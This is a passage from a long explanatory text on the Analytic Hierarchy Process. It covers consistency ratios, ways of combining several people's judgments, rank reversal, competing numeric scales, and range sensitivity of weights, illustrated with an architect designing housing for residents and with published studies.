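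The limit's history supports this reading. Obata and Shiraishi point out that Saaty first set 0.10 as the limit for the consistency index, with no theoretical basis, and kept the same figure when he replaced the index with the ratio. The two limits differ, because an index of 0.10 corresponds to a ratio of 0.17 for three items and 0.08 for six. In the hospice paper, Saaty lowers the limit on the ratio to about 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four, and keeps 0.10 for five or more.

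Saaty did not always meet his own limit of 0.10 for the consistency ratio. In his 1990 example of a family buying a house, the matrix comparing the eight criteria has a ratio of 0.169, and the family went ahead despite it.

Other researchers choose their own limits. The study of bowel tests that used the 1 to 4 scale excluded patients whose ratio was above 0.15. *Shaping an Effective Health Information Website on Rare Diseases* kept respondents up to 0.2, though the formula it gives for the ratio is the one for the index. Person A would have failed by any of these standards. A different measure could also give a different result. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) shows that a matrix can be extremely inconsistent by one index and almost consistent by another.

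A low ratio can also mean that the respondent did not think hard. Someone who ticks "equal" for all fifteen pairs gets a ratio of 0. The architect should therefore treat a ratio above 0.10 as a reason to review the answers, and also review a few of the sets that pass.

### From weights to options

Once the criteria have weights, the analyst can score each option on each criterion. An option's overall score is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by its criterion's weight. In a tree with several levels, the architect uses the overall weights, which she finds by multiplying down the branches as she did for the guest entrance. A score of 0.5 on a consequence with an overall weight of 0.18 adds 0.09 to a design's total.

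The scores can come from the same kind of comparison. In Saaty's house example, the family compared three houses in pairs on each of the eight criteria, asking how much better one was than another. The eigenvector of each of the eight small matrices gave the houses' scores:

| Criterion | Weight | House A | House B | House C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.173 | 0.754 | 0.181 | 0.065 |
| Bus service | 0.054 | 0.233 | 0.055 | 0.713 |
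| Neighbourhood | 0.188 | 0.754 | 0.065 | 0.181 |
| Age | 0.018 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Yard | 0.031 | 0.674 | 0.101 | 0.226 |
| Modern facilities | 0.036 | 0.747 | 0.060 | 0.193 |
| General condition | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Financing | 0.333 | 0.072 | 0.650 | 0.278 |
| **Overall** | | **0.396** | **0.341** | **0.263** |

The family bought House A, which had the highest overall score although it was the worst on financing, the criterion with the largest weight. Financing contributed only 0.072 × 0.333, or 0.024, to its score, while its neighbourhood contributed 0.142 and its size 0.130.

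The result is less certain than its three decimal places make it look. If financing had a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.333, and the other weights shrank in proportion, House B would draw level. The criteria matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.169, so the family's answers hardly determine the financing weight to within 0.06. Saaty lists this kind of test, called sensitivity analysis, as the last step of the AHP, and a designer should do it before presenting a winner to anyone.

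Comparing many options in pairs is laborious, and each new option requires more comparisons. Saaty's alternative is to compare grades once and then rate each option by itself. In his staff appraisal example, the grades for an employee's potential are "great", "average" and "below average", with scores of 0.750, 0.171 and 0.078. Potential has a weight of 0.466, so a "great" rating adds about 0.35 to an employee's total score. The architect could set up grades for "can sleep during the day", perhaps based on the noise level in the bedroom with the trumpet playing upstairs. If an engineer then proposed a new kind of floor, the architect could rate it without asking the residents for new comparisons.

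## Combining the judgments of several people

Each resident's ratings produce weights for that resident only, but the architect is designing one building for forty households. She can get a single set of weights for all of them in three ways. The residents can meet and agree on a rating for each pair. They can rate the pairs separately, and the architect can combine their ratings into one matrix before she calculates any weights. Or she can calculate each resident's weights first and then average them.

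Pauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of different approaches applied in Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe a careful way to run the discussion. They wanted to know what people with rare diseases would look for first on an information website. Each member of a small group rated a pair alone, and the researchers then showed all the ratings on a screen without names. The members explained their reasons and settled on one rating, which was sometimes higher or lower than any of them had given alone. This works with three or four people at a table, but with forty households the architect will probably have to collect ratings separately and combine them arithmetically.

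### Combining ratings

Taking the ordinary average of several people's ratings can make whichever item is written first seem more important. Suppose ten residents compare privacy with sociability, meaning a building where neighbours get to know one another. Six rate privacy 5 times as important as sociability, and four rate sociability 5 times as important as privacy. If the architect writes privacy first, she enters six 5s and four 1/5s, and the average of 3.08 makes privacy about three times as important. If she writes sociability first, she enters four 5s and six 1/5s, and the average of 2.12 makes sociability about twice as important.

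The geometric mean, which can also turn one person's rows into weights, avoids this. The architect multiplies the ten ratings and takes the tenth root. Four of the 5s cancel the four 1/5s, leaving 5 × 5 = 25, and the tenth root of 25 is 1.38. If she starts from sociability, she gets the tenth root of 1/25, or 1/1.38, so the combined ratings are reciprocals of each other, as they are in one person's matrix.

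The mathematician János Aczél and Thomas Saaty proved in 1983 that the geometric mean is the only rule that meets certain conditions, which Forman and Peniwati (1996) summarise in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. The combined ratings must stay reciprocal. If everyone gives the same rating, the group's rating must match it, and if everyone's rating doubles, the group's must double too. Each person's rating must also enter the formula separately. Without this last condition, the median would qualify as well, at least for an odd number of people. In the example the median is 5, so the four residents who want sociability would have no effect on the result.

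### Combining finished weights

A resident who rates privacy 5 times as important gives it a weight of 5/6, or 0.83, and gives sociability 0.17. The other four residents have the same weights the other way round. The architect can average these, or she can calculate weights from the combined rating of 1.38:

| | Privacy | Sociability |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six residents | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Each of the four residents | 0.17 | 0.83 |
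| Weights from the combined rating | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Average of the ten residents' weights | 0.57 | 0.43 |

In the journal version of their paper (1998), Forman and Peniwati propose that the analyst should combine the members' ratings if the group acts as a unit, and their weights if they act as separate individuals with their own values. The board of the housing association acts as a unit because it has to adopt one policy. The residents are separate households that share a staircase, so the architect should average their weights. She can use an ordinary or a geometric mean, and Forman and Peniwati see the ordinary one as simpler and more familiar.

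In the table the choice makes a difference of only 0.01, but it can matter more once people also compare options. In the 1996 paper, Forman and Peniwati imagine three people who compare options A and B on three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two people prefer B by 2 to 1 and the third prefers A by 99 to 1. The second criterion is similar, but a different person strongly prefers A. On the last criterion, all three prefer B by 9 to 1. Each person's scores put B ahead overall. But the geometric mean favours A by about 3 to 1 on each of the first two criteria, so the combined ratings put A ahead, although nobody preferred it overall.

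The example depends on extreme answers, since the combined ratings also select B if 9 replaces 99. Still, R. Ramanathan and L. S. Ganesh had used a similar case in 1994 to argue against combining ratings at all, because the result breaks the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer an option that all its members prefer. Forman and Peniwati reply that the principle is irrelevant to a group that acts as a unit, since its members have given up their own preferences for the good of the organisation. That may be true of a company's managers, but it would be a poor justification for giving ten tenants a building that none of them would have picked.

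### When the average describes nobody

None of the ten residents has a mild preference, although the combined weights of 0.58 and 0.42 suggest a mild preference for privacy. If the architect designs for the average, she may build slightly thicker walls and a small common room, leaving the six residents who favor privacy without enough quiet and the four who favor company without enough of it. If she knows about the split, she can put some flats at the quiet end of the building and others around a shared landing.

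The consistency ratio does not show whether people agree with each other. With two criteria, each person gives only one rating, so no inconsistency is possible. With more criteria the ratio can be misleading, because a large enough group will produce a combined matrix with an acceptable ratio even when the individual matrices do not have one, as Klaus Goepel, who develops AHP software, explains in BPMSG's *AHP Group Consensus Indicator*. Goepel proposes a separate measure of how far people's weights overlap, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and he treats anything below 50 per cent as practically no consensus. BPMSG also points out that two totally opposite judgments combine into weights of 50/50, the same result as when two people both answer "equal".

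Saaty and Vargas, in *Dispersion Of Group Judgments*, test whether a group's ratings of a single pair agree closely enough to be combined. For each rating, they divide the larger of the rating and the group's geometric mean by the smaller. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios, which they call the geometric dispersion. In the example, the six residents' rating of 5 is 3.6 times the combined rating, and the combined rating is 6.9 times the other four's rating of 1/5, so the geometric dispersion is 4.7. Saaty and Vargas's formula gives an average of about 2.5 for ten people who answer at random, so these residents disagree more than a random group does on average. They accept the combined rating only if fewer than 5 per cent of random groups would show so little spread.

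A group can pass this test even if one member's needs differ sharply from everyone else's. Suppose nine residents rate sociability 3 times as important as privacy, while the night nurse rates privacy 5 times as important as sociability. The dispersion is only 1.6, which passes, and the combined rating makes sociability 2.3 times as important. So the architect should also look at the individual ratings for each pair, which takes a few minutes for forty households.

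With several criteria, patterns are harder to see by eye, but software can compare every person's weights with every other person's and sort people into clusters. BPMSG's *Group Consensus Cluster Analysis* shows a case with 72 participants who fall into three clear clusters. Because the software uses only people's answers, the architect would still have to go back to the ladders to find out whether the six who want privacy work nights, have noisy children or just dislike their neighbours. She can report each cluster's weights and size next to the overall average. If a cluster has one or two members, she should ask their permission first, because everyone in the building will know who they are.

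Most AHP writers have advised a divided group to keep talking until it agrees. Scala, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making with Dispersion in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, point out that people may be unable to meet or unwilling to change their minds. Their case concerned spare parts for nuclear power stations. They give each person a different weight using principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a set of data, and then take a weighted geometric mean. This seems reasonable for engineers who are all trying to judge the same thing, but the residents are stating their own wishes. The four who want company are not making an error by disagreeing with the six who want quiet, so a statistical pattern in their judgments is no reason to give anyone's wishes less weight.

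### Do groups answer differently from individuals?

Pauer and colleagues tested this with the same 15-comparison questionnaire on rare diseases. Thirty-six patients and four relatives answered it in individual interviews, and another eleven people answered it in three discussion groups. The researchers kept only sets of answers with a consistency ratio of 0.2 or less, which left 31 individuals and all three groups.

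The individuals' and groups' rankings were similar. Both put medical questions first and social counselling second, though the groups ranked news about current events higher. Their ratings differed more. Most of the groups' ratings lay between 1 and 5 and none was 7 or above, a statistically significant difference from the individuals' ratings (*p* = 0.0027). The cause is unclear. Discussion may have moderated people's views, or members with strong opinions may have given way. The three groups also produced only 45 ratings and consisted of different people from those interviewed individually.

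Pauer and colleagues also combined the individuals' weights by the ordinary mean, the geometric mean and the median. A few items changed places, but the order stayed much the same. They prefer the geometric mean or the median because a few extreme answers can shift the ordinary mean a long way. They recommend group discussion for scarce goods, where people will have to compromise anyway, and individual interviews for goods that one person can have without depriving another. They add that people may not speak truthfully about intimate matters in front of others. Both parts of this advice apply to the flats, because the budget is scarce but a woman who wants a second lock may have reasons that she won't give in a meeting.

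### Patients, relatives and physicians

A companion study by the same research centre, *Shaping an Effective Health Information Website on Rare Diseases*, kept three groups of stakeholders apart. It collected questionnaires from 120 patients, 24 family members and 32 physicians, and analysed the 67, 16 and 25 whose answers were consistent enough. The weights for the four main kinds of information were:

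| | Patients | Family members | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical issues | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Research | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Social help | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Current events | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The researchers had expected the three groups to want the same things, since relatives and physicians mostly search on patients' behalf. Yet patients and physicians differed significantly on 5 of the 13 items, patients and family members on 3, and physicians and family members on 2. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in that many tests, not ten. Within medical issues, family members gave a description of the disease 0.56 and therapy 0.20, whereas patients put therapy first with 0.37. (The study's discussion says that physicians put therapy last, but its table shows that family members did.)

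These figures are less solid than they look, for two reasons. Removing inconsistent answers excluded 44 per cent of the patients but only 22 per cent of the physicians, so patients fell from 68 to 62 per cent of the people counted. Medical information also ranked joint last among these patients, although it ranked first in Pauer's study, which used the same four headings. The companion study does not explain the reversal. Most of its questionnaires were collected online, and people may answer differently without an interviewer to help, but that is a guess.

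### Who gets how many votes

If the website could have only one layout, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each group. Weighting every respondent equally gives patients most of the influence because there are more of them, while weighting every group equally gives 16 family members as much influence as 67 patients. Either way, the analyst raises each person's rating to the power of that person's share of the total weight and multiplies the results. Among the ten residents, giving the two camps equal shares would change the combined rating from 1.38 to 1, so privacy would no longer be ahead.

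Deciding how much each person's judgments should count is harder. Saaty suggests building a second hierarchy to weight the members of the group, with criteria such as expertise, experience and persuasive ability. Expertise might be a good reason to listen to an engineer about drains, but it's hard to see why a tenant's wish for a quieter bedroom should count more because the tenant is persuasive. Forman and Peniwati ask who would make the comparisons in that second hierarchy. If the members do it themselves, the analyst has to decide how much each member's opinion should count there too, and the same problem repeats without end. They note that one way to stop is to count everyone equally at that stage.

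*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar early case outside the AHP. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry spare food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations were receiving 70 per cent of the donations. The staff wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, which would have to weigh the recipients' need against the volunteers' driving time. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient may not be the neediest.

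Staff, volunteers, donors and people from the recipient organisations took part, but the people who eat the food did not. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients for a donation, described by factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation, and chose one from each pair. A program then estimated the weights on those factors that best explained the participant's choices, allowing for some randomness. Participants did not have to say how many times more important poverty was than travel time, as they would in the AHP.

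Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor, and chose whether their rule or the fitted model represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. One staff member found that her rule favoured poor areas, while her choices between pairs favoured short drives. She decided that the choices were closer to what mattered in practice. AHP weights could also differ from people's choices, because the AHP's questions about criteria are more like writing a scoring rule than choosing between pairs.

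For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines these rankings. With three options, each ranking gives 2 points to its first option, 1 to its second and none to its last. If one ranking is a, b, c and another is b, c, a, then b wins with 3 points, against 2 for a and 1 for c. The rule uses only the order of the options, so a strong preference counts the same as a weak one.

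All but one of the participants thought that the groups' votes should depend on their roles. Lee and colleagues asked them to divide up the voting power, averaged their answers, and split each group's share evenly among its members:

| Group | Share of the votes | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
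| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Of the 15 people with reported answers, 13 gave the staff the largest share because the staff run the operation and know the whole of it. Fourteen, including donors, put the donors last or joint last because donors have no part in what happens after the food leaves. But only two of the six donors finished the study, so mostly other people set the donors' share so low. Splitting each group's share evenly among its members also gave one employee's model about as much weight as the models of five recipient organisations.

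The charity's screen shows the staff how each group ranked a recommended recipient, as well as the overall score, so the voting does not hide disagreements. One volunteer liked this because the staff had given little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. The groups' average weights also showed that many volunteers cared less about short drives than the staff had thought.

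Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The median poverty rate in the areas it would have sent food to was 21.6 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent under the staff's actual choices, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. They compared the algorithm only with the staff's choices and random ones, not with versions using other voting shares. The results therefore do not show whether giving the staff 46 per cent of the votes made the outcome better or worse than equal shares would have.

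## Disputes over what the weights mean

However the architect combines the residents' answers, she gets a weight for each criterion and a total score for each design. Since the early 1980s, critics have argued that these numbers depend partly on things the residents have no opinion about, such as how many designs are being compared and which number the analyst substitutes for the word "strongly". Saaty and his co-workers have replied to most of the criticisms, with mixed success.

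### When a copy changes the winner

In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example in which adding a copy of the best option makes a different option win. This is called a rank reversal, a change in the order of existing options that happens only because another option is added or removed. The scores below come from a version of the example in Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*. The labels are invented, and each criterion has a weight of one third.

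| | Quiet | Company | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Design B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Design C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 18 |

The AHP divides each score by its column total and then applies the weights:

A: ⅓ × (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18) = 0.45

B: ⅓ × (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18) = 0.47

Design C gets 0.08, so B wins. Then an engineer hands in design D, which is identical to B. The column totals rise to 20, 12 and 27:

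A: ⅓ × (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27) = 0.37

B and D: ⅓ × (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27) = 0.29

A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. The copy adds a second quiet design, which raises the total for quiet from 11 to 20 and cuts B's lead over A on that criterion from 0.73 to 0.40. The total for company rises only from 11 to 12, so A's lead there falls only from 0.73 to 0.67.

Saaty and his supporters accept that adding a copy of one option can reverse the ranking of the others, but they argue that the reversal can be right. *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) describes a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats, but buys the other after learning that the shop has a second copy of her favorite, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. The example is convincing for hats, but a resident who wants a quiet building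 has no reason to value it less because the architect has drawn another just like it.

Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas objected that D was an exact copy of B. According to a 2025 paper by Peng, Liu and Wu, James Dyer replied with a near copy that scores 8 on the first and third criteria, where B scores 9. Adding it still puts A ahead of B, by 0.37 to 0.30. Peng and colleagues try to remove the reversal by treating 8 and 9 as equal, since the 1 to 9 scale has no 9/8. A and B then tie at 0.46 without the copy, and adding it puts A ahead by 0.37 to 0.28, so the copy still decides the winner even though the ranking has not strictly reversed.

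Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argued that the AHP's rankings are arbitrary because the method assumes people can weight the criteria independently of the options. He proposed combining the AHP with multiattribute utility theory, in which a criterion's weight depends on how far the options differ on it.

Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, show what goes wrong in the calculation. Once scores are shares of a total, a criterion's weight stands for the importance of everything the listed options provide on it, so if a new option raises that total, the weight has to grow in proportion. In the example, the three weights would grow by 20/11, 12/11 and 27/18, and become 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34 after rescaling. B then beats A by the same ratio as before, 1.04 to 1. But the weight of quiet has gone from 0.33 to 0.41 without anyone asking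 the residents, so it can't simply measure how much they care about quiet.

### Scoring against the best option

Belton and Gear proposed a simpler correction, dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. A then gets ⅓ × (1/9 + 1 + 8/9) = 0.67, and B gets ⅓ × (1 + 1/9 + 1) = 0.70. Adding a copy of B changes neither number.

The correction fails if a new option beats the old best score on a criterion. Suppose design E is twice as quiet as B, with a score of 18, but scores only 1 on company and cost. B's quiet score falls to a half, and A overtakes B by 0.65 to 0.54, although E comes third with 0.41. Saaty and Vargas made this kind of objection in 1984. Belton and Gear answered the next year that the weights should change when an option is added, which is close to Dyer's view and to Wedley and Wijnmalen's.

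Saaty later adopted a second version of the AHP, the ideal mode, which scores each option against the best one. The main software packages offer both versions. The usual advice, as Ishizaka and Siraj summarise it, is to use shares of the total when the list is final or when the other options ought to matter, as with the hats, and to use the ideal mode when the list may grow and new options should not affect the rest. The architect's list may well grow, but she can do better than the ideal mode by scoring every design against a fixed standard, such as set grades for bedroom noise. Ishizaka and Siraj note that rank reversal also occurs with the Borda rule, which the Pittsburgh food charity used to combine its rankings.

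Dropping a criterion can also cause a reversal. Wedley and Wijnmalen use an example from Finan and Hurley (2002) that applies to the advice to remove items on which the designs do not differ. Suppose security has a weight of 0.55, and within it fire safety has 0.6, locks 0.2 and lighting 0.2. All designs are equally safe from fire, so the architect removes fire safety and rescales the other two to 0.5 each. The overall weight of locks then rises from 0.11 to 0.275. In Finan and Hurley's numbers, the second of two options led by 0.523 to 0.477 before an item was removed this way and trailed by 0.49 to 0.51 afterward. It would have kept its lead, by 0.53 to 0.47, if the analyst had calculated the overall weights first, then removed the item and rescaled all the remaining weights. Saaty and colleagues also blame the rescaling, and advise keeping the criterion.

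### The number behind "strongly"

Saaty's scale converts "strongly more important" to 5, but other researchers have proposed other conversions. *Evaluating scales for pairwise comparisons* (Cavallo and Ishizaka, 2022) compares eight. In the table, *x* is the step on the scale, with "strongly" at step 5. The last column shows the weight of a criterion that a person rates strongly more important than each of six others, which are rated equally important.

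| Scale | Rule | "Strongly" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saaty's | *x* | 5 | 0.45 |
| Power | *x*² | 25 | 0.81 |
| Geometric | doubles at each step | 16 | 0.73 |
| Logarithmic | log₂(*x* + 1) | 2.58 | 0.30 |
| Square root | √*x* | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Inverse linear | 9/(10 − *x*) | 1.80 | 0.23 |
| Balanced | equal steps in weight | 2.33 | 0.28 |
| Balanced power | rises by equal ratios to 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

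The balanced scale responds to Salo and Hämäläinen's complaint that Saaty's scale spaces the weights unevenly. With two items, moving from 1 to 2 on Saaty's scale raises the stronger item's weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. Each step on the balanced scale changes the weight by 0.05. BPMSG's *Why the AHP Balanced Scale is not balanced* points out that these steps are even only for two items. For seven criteria, a corrected version gives the favored criterion a weight of 0.37.

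Saaty defends the scale by arguing that it reproduces known quantities. Saaty and colleagues describe an audience of about 30 people who agreed on pairwise judgments of how much Americans consume of seven drinks. The shares calculated from these judgments were 0.327 for water and 0.177 for coffee, against true shares of 0.330 and 0.180. The calculated share for wine was nearly double the true one, but the overall match is impressive.

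Cavallo and Ishizaka got a very different result with 66 architecture students in Naples. The students looked at a map that gave the distances and used words such as "weakly" or "strongly" to judge how much farther one city was from Naples than another. They did this for cities in the surrounding region, in Italy and in Europe. The researchers discarded 14 students who had picked a wrong city as the farther one or contradicted themselves, then checked which scale for converting the words to numbers came closest to the true ratios for each remaining student. The inverse linear scale was the best match for 28, 28 and 37 of the 52 students in the three problems, and Saaty's scale was the best match for none. Saaty's scale was off by an average factor of 2.1 to 2.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 for the inverse linear scale.

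The results for drinks and distances may differ because the quantities cover different ranges. Americans drink about 33 times as much water as wine, so comparing drinks requires large numbers. In two of the three sets of cities, no distance was more than about 3.5 times another, and a student who calls twice the distance "strongly farther" will make 5, the AHP's number for "strongly", look too high. This explanation fits *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements* (Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo, 1997), in which people adjusted the heights of bars to show what the phrases meant to them. The meaning varied from person to person and with the set of things they were comparing. There is no true ratio of privacy to quiet to check against, so no experiment with distances can establish the right number for them.

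With the balanced scale and the geometric mean, Person A, the medical ethics student whose weights appeared earlier, still ranks autonomy first and truth-telling last, but autonomy's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.22 and truth-telling's rises from 0.05 to 0.09. Confidentiality, at 0.20, moves past justice, at 0.19. The architect can run the same check on her residents' answers in a few minutes. A difference that depends on the scale is a poor basis for a design decision.

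### Weights that contradict the answers

Suppose a resident compares a secure front door, quiet, a lift, a balcony, a courtyard and storage. She rates the door 2 over each of the other five, quiet 4 over each of the last four, and those four equal to one another. The eigenvector method gives quiet a weight of 0.33, the door 0.28 and the others 0.10 each, so quiet outranks the door even though she preferred the door when comparing the two directly. The geometric mean also ranks quiet first. Her consistency ratio is about 0.04, so a routine check would pass her answers.

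The indirect comparisons cause this. She rated the door 2 and quiet 4 against the lift, which implies that the door is half as important as quiet. Her ratings against the balcony, the courtyard and the storage imply the same, and together the four outweigh her one direct answer. Yet weights of 0.34 for the door, 0.30 for quiet and 0.09 for each of the other four would have kept every pair in the order she gave.

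Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick proved in 2008 that weights taken from the eigenvector can violate a condition they called order preservation, and argued that no method for helping people decide should violate it. The condition has two parts. If a person rates one item above another, the first must get the larger weight. If she prefers the first item to the second more strongly than a third to a fourth, the ratio of the first weight to the second must also be larger than the ratio of the third to the fourth.

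Saaty and colleagues reply that the condition uses only direct answers, whereas the eigenvector also uses indirect ones. They also object that enforcing the condition changes people's judgments without asking them. Ishizaka and Siraj blame the contradictions in the answers, since consistent answers always satisfy the condition. They give a matrix with a consistency ratio of 0.07 in which a person rates *b* twice as important as *a*, but *a* gets the higher weight, 0.34 against 0.31. When they delete a fifth item, *e*, *b* moves ahead, 0.42 to 0.34.

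In that matrix, though, the person also rated *a* 4 over *e* and called *b* and *e* equal. No weights can put *b* above *a*, *a* above *e*, and *b* equal to *e*, so any method would have to contradict at least one of the person's answers. The resident with the front door is a harder case for the defenders, because her answers do form a clear order and the calculation changed it. She may, on reflection, agree that quiet comes first, or she may have meant what she said about the door and been careless about the rest.

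Software that repairs contradictory answers automatically may not bring them closer to what the respondent prefers. In an experiment described by Cavallo and Ishizaka, 18 people ranked cars with the AHP, and an algorithm then removed the contradictions from their answers. Most participants said the repaired version did not represent their preferences any better. Ishizaka and Siraj prefer to warn respondents while they are still filling in the matrix, as soon as an answer clashes badly with earlier ones. If such warnings are not available, the architect can compare each resident's weights with her direct answers and ask about any pair whose order is reversed.

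### Importance without a range

When the architect asks a tenant whether low rent matters more than quiet, she doesn't say how much rent or how much quiet. Suppose the tenant answers that rent matters twice as much, which gives rent a weight of 0.67 and quiet a weight of 0.33. One design costs £600 a month and has 45 decibels of noise in the bedrooms, and another costs £610 and has 30. Many methods give the best option on a criterion a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, so the cheaper design wins by 0.67 to 0.33, even though it saves only £10 a month and is 15 decibels louder. If the rents were £600 and £700, the tenant might well want that result, but the scores are the same in both cases.

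The AHP avoids this if the analyst scores rents by their ratio, because £600 and £610 then get almost equal scores. But if people compare the designs by judgment, a tenant who calls the £600 flat "moderately" better on rent gives it three-quarters of the score for a difference of £10.

Under multiattribute utility theory, a criterion's weight must increase when its range widens, but people adjust their weights much less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* and found too little adjustment with both methods they tested. On an index where 1 means full adjustment, their participants averaged 0.34. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) found that weights from direct questions about importance did not change with the range.

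Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) had college students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, then changed the attributes' ranges. The students barely changed their weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt thought that people already have plausible ranges in mind and see no reason to revise their views after a minor change in the list of options. This is sensible, since a tenant who calls rent important is probably thinking of rents in her town, and her answer means something. But the architect doesn't know which rents she has in mind and may multiply her weight by scores from a completely different range.

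Saaty and colleagues object to the theory itself because they think it turns weights into scaling constants, which only convert one unit into another, when weights ought to express importance. They argue that a criterion with a long history can be important independently of any particular options. This seems right for a value such as security, but it is harder to apply to a rent difference of £10.

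In swing weighting, the question states the range over which each criterion varies. The architect describes a building that is as bad as the worst design on every criterion, with 45 decibels in the bedrooms, a rent of £610 and nowhere for guests to sleep, and asks which single improvement the tenant would make first. The tenant chooses the reduction to 30 decibels, which gets 100 points, then rates the other changes against it, giving a guest room 60 points and the £10 saving in rent 20. Dividing by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.56 for quiet, 0.33 for guests and 0.11 for rent. If the rents ran from £600 to £700 instead and the tenant valued every pound equally, the £100 saving would get 200 points and rent would have a weight of 0.56.

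Swing weights also have problems. Fischer tested them along with trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing a person would give up for another. The highest index value in his experiments was 0.78, short of full adjustment. Trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) examines another weakness, people's tendency to stay close to the number they start from. Swing questions also need real or imagined designs, which the architect may not have when she first talks to residents.

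Pairwise comparisons can include a stated range. Salo and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argue that the AHP's comparisons make sense if people compare differences between options. A tenant would then be asked how many times more they would gain by going from 45 to 30 decibels than by saving £10 a month. This question is longer than "Which is more important?", but two tenants who answer it are at least comparing the same changes.

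### Do other methods agree?

If the AHP's weights were mostly products of its scale and calculations, a method without them should rank the items differently. Schmidt, Babac and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Measuring patients' priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process in comparison with Best-Worst-Scaling*. The study was part of the research on the rare-disease website and involved 39 people in Germany, 31 women and 8 men. Each participant ordered cards naming the kinds of information, answered the 15 AHP comparisons and did a best-worst scaling task. In best-worst scaling, people pick the most and least important of a few items at a time. The participants did this for seven sets, and the researchers counted the choices.

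| | Best-worst scaling | AHP | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main kinds of information** | | | |
| Medical issues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Social support | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Current events | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Within medical issues** | | | |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Disease patterns | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Within research** | | | |
| Study results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current studies | 2 | 2 | 2 |
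| Registries | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Within social support** | | | |
| Self-help | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal advice | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Psychosocial counselling | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The AHP and best-worst scaling ranked two pairs differently, and the AHP weights within each pair were almost equal (0.354 for diagnosis and 0.342 for treatment, 0.220 for counselling and 0.213 for legal advice). At each level, the correlation between the two sets of rankings was between 0.54 and 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

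The cards are weaker evidence. They lay beside the questionnaire during the AHP questions, and the interviewers pointed out any conflicts, so the cards and the AHP answers were bound to agree. The agreement with best-worst scaling is limited to rank order. Schmidt and colleagues could not compare the weights because the two methods use different scales, so the study can't show whether medical issues deserve a weight of 0.37 or 0.60. Within the AHP, self-help ranked anywhere from 7th to 13th out of 13, depending on how the researchers combined the participants' answers.

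Schmidt and colleagues also report a study by van Til and colleagues (2014) that compared five methods, including pairwise comparisons and best-worst scaling. The methods agreed for the group but not for individuals, and pairwise comparisons differed most from a five-point rating scale. So the architect can have some confidence in the order for a whole building, but less in the weights of any single tenant, such as the nurse.

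The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei published in 2015, is a different technique from best-worst scaling, despite the similar name. It requires fewer comparisons than the AHP. With six criteria, a respondent names the most and least important, rates the most important against each of the other five, and rates each of the remaining four against the least important. That takes 9 comparisons instead of 15, and with ten criteria it takes 17 instead of 45. A computer then finds the weights that minimize the largest gap between their ratios and the respondent's answers.

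Geerten van de Kaa and colleagues (2020) brought this method into value sensitive design in *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design*. They weighted the values at stake in smart meters, which report a household's energy use to the supplier, for three kinds of acceptance: social and political, market, and household. The shorter questionnaire helps when respondents are tired, but the answers still run from 1 to 9, so the dispute about "strongly" still applies. The problem of ranges also remains, because someone who rates privacy against another value might be picturing a meter that sends one reading a month or one that sends a reading every fifteen minutes.

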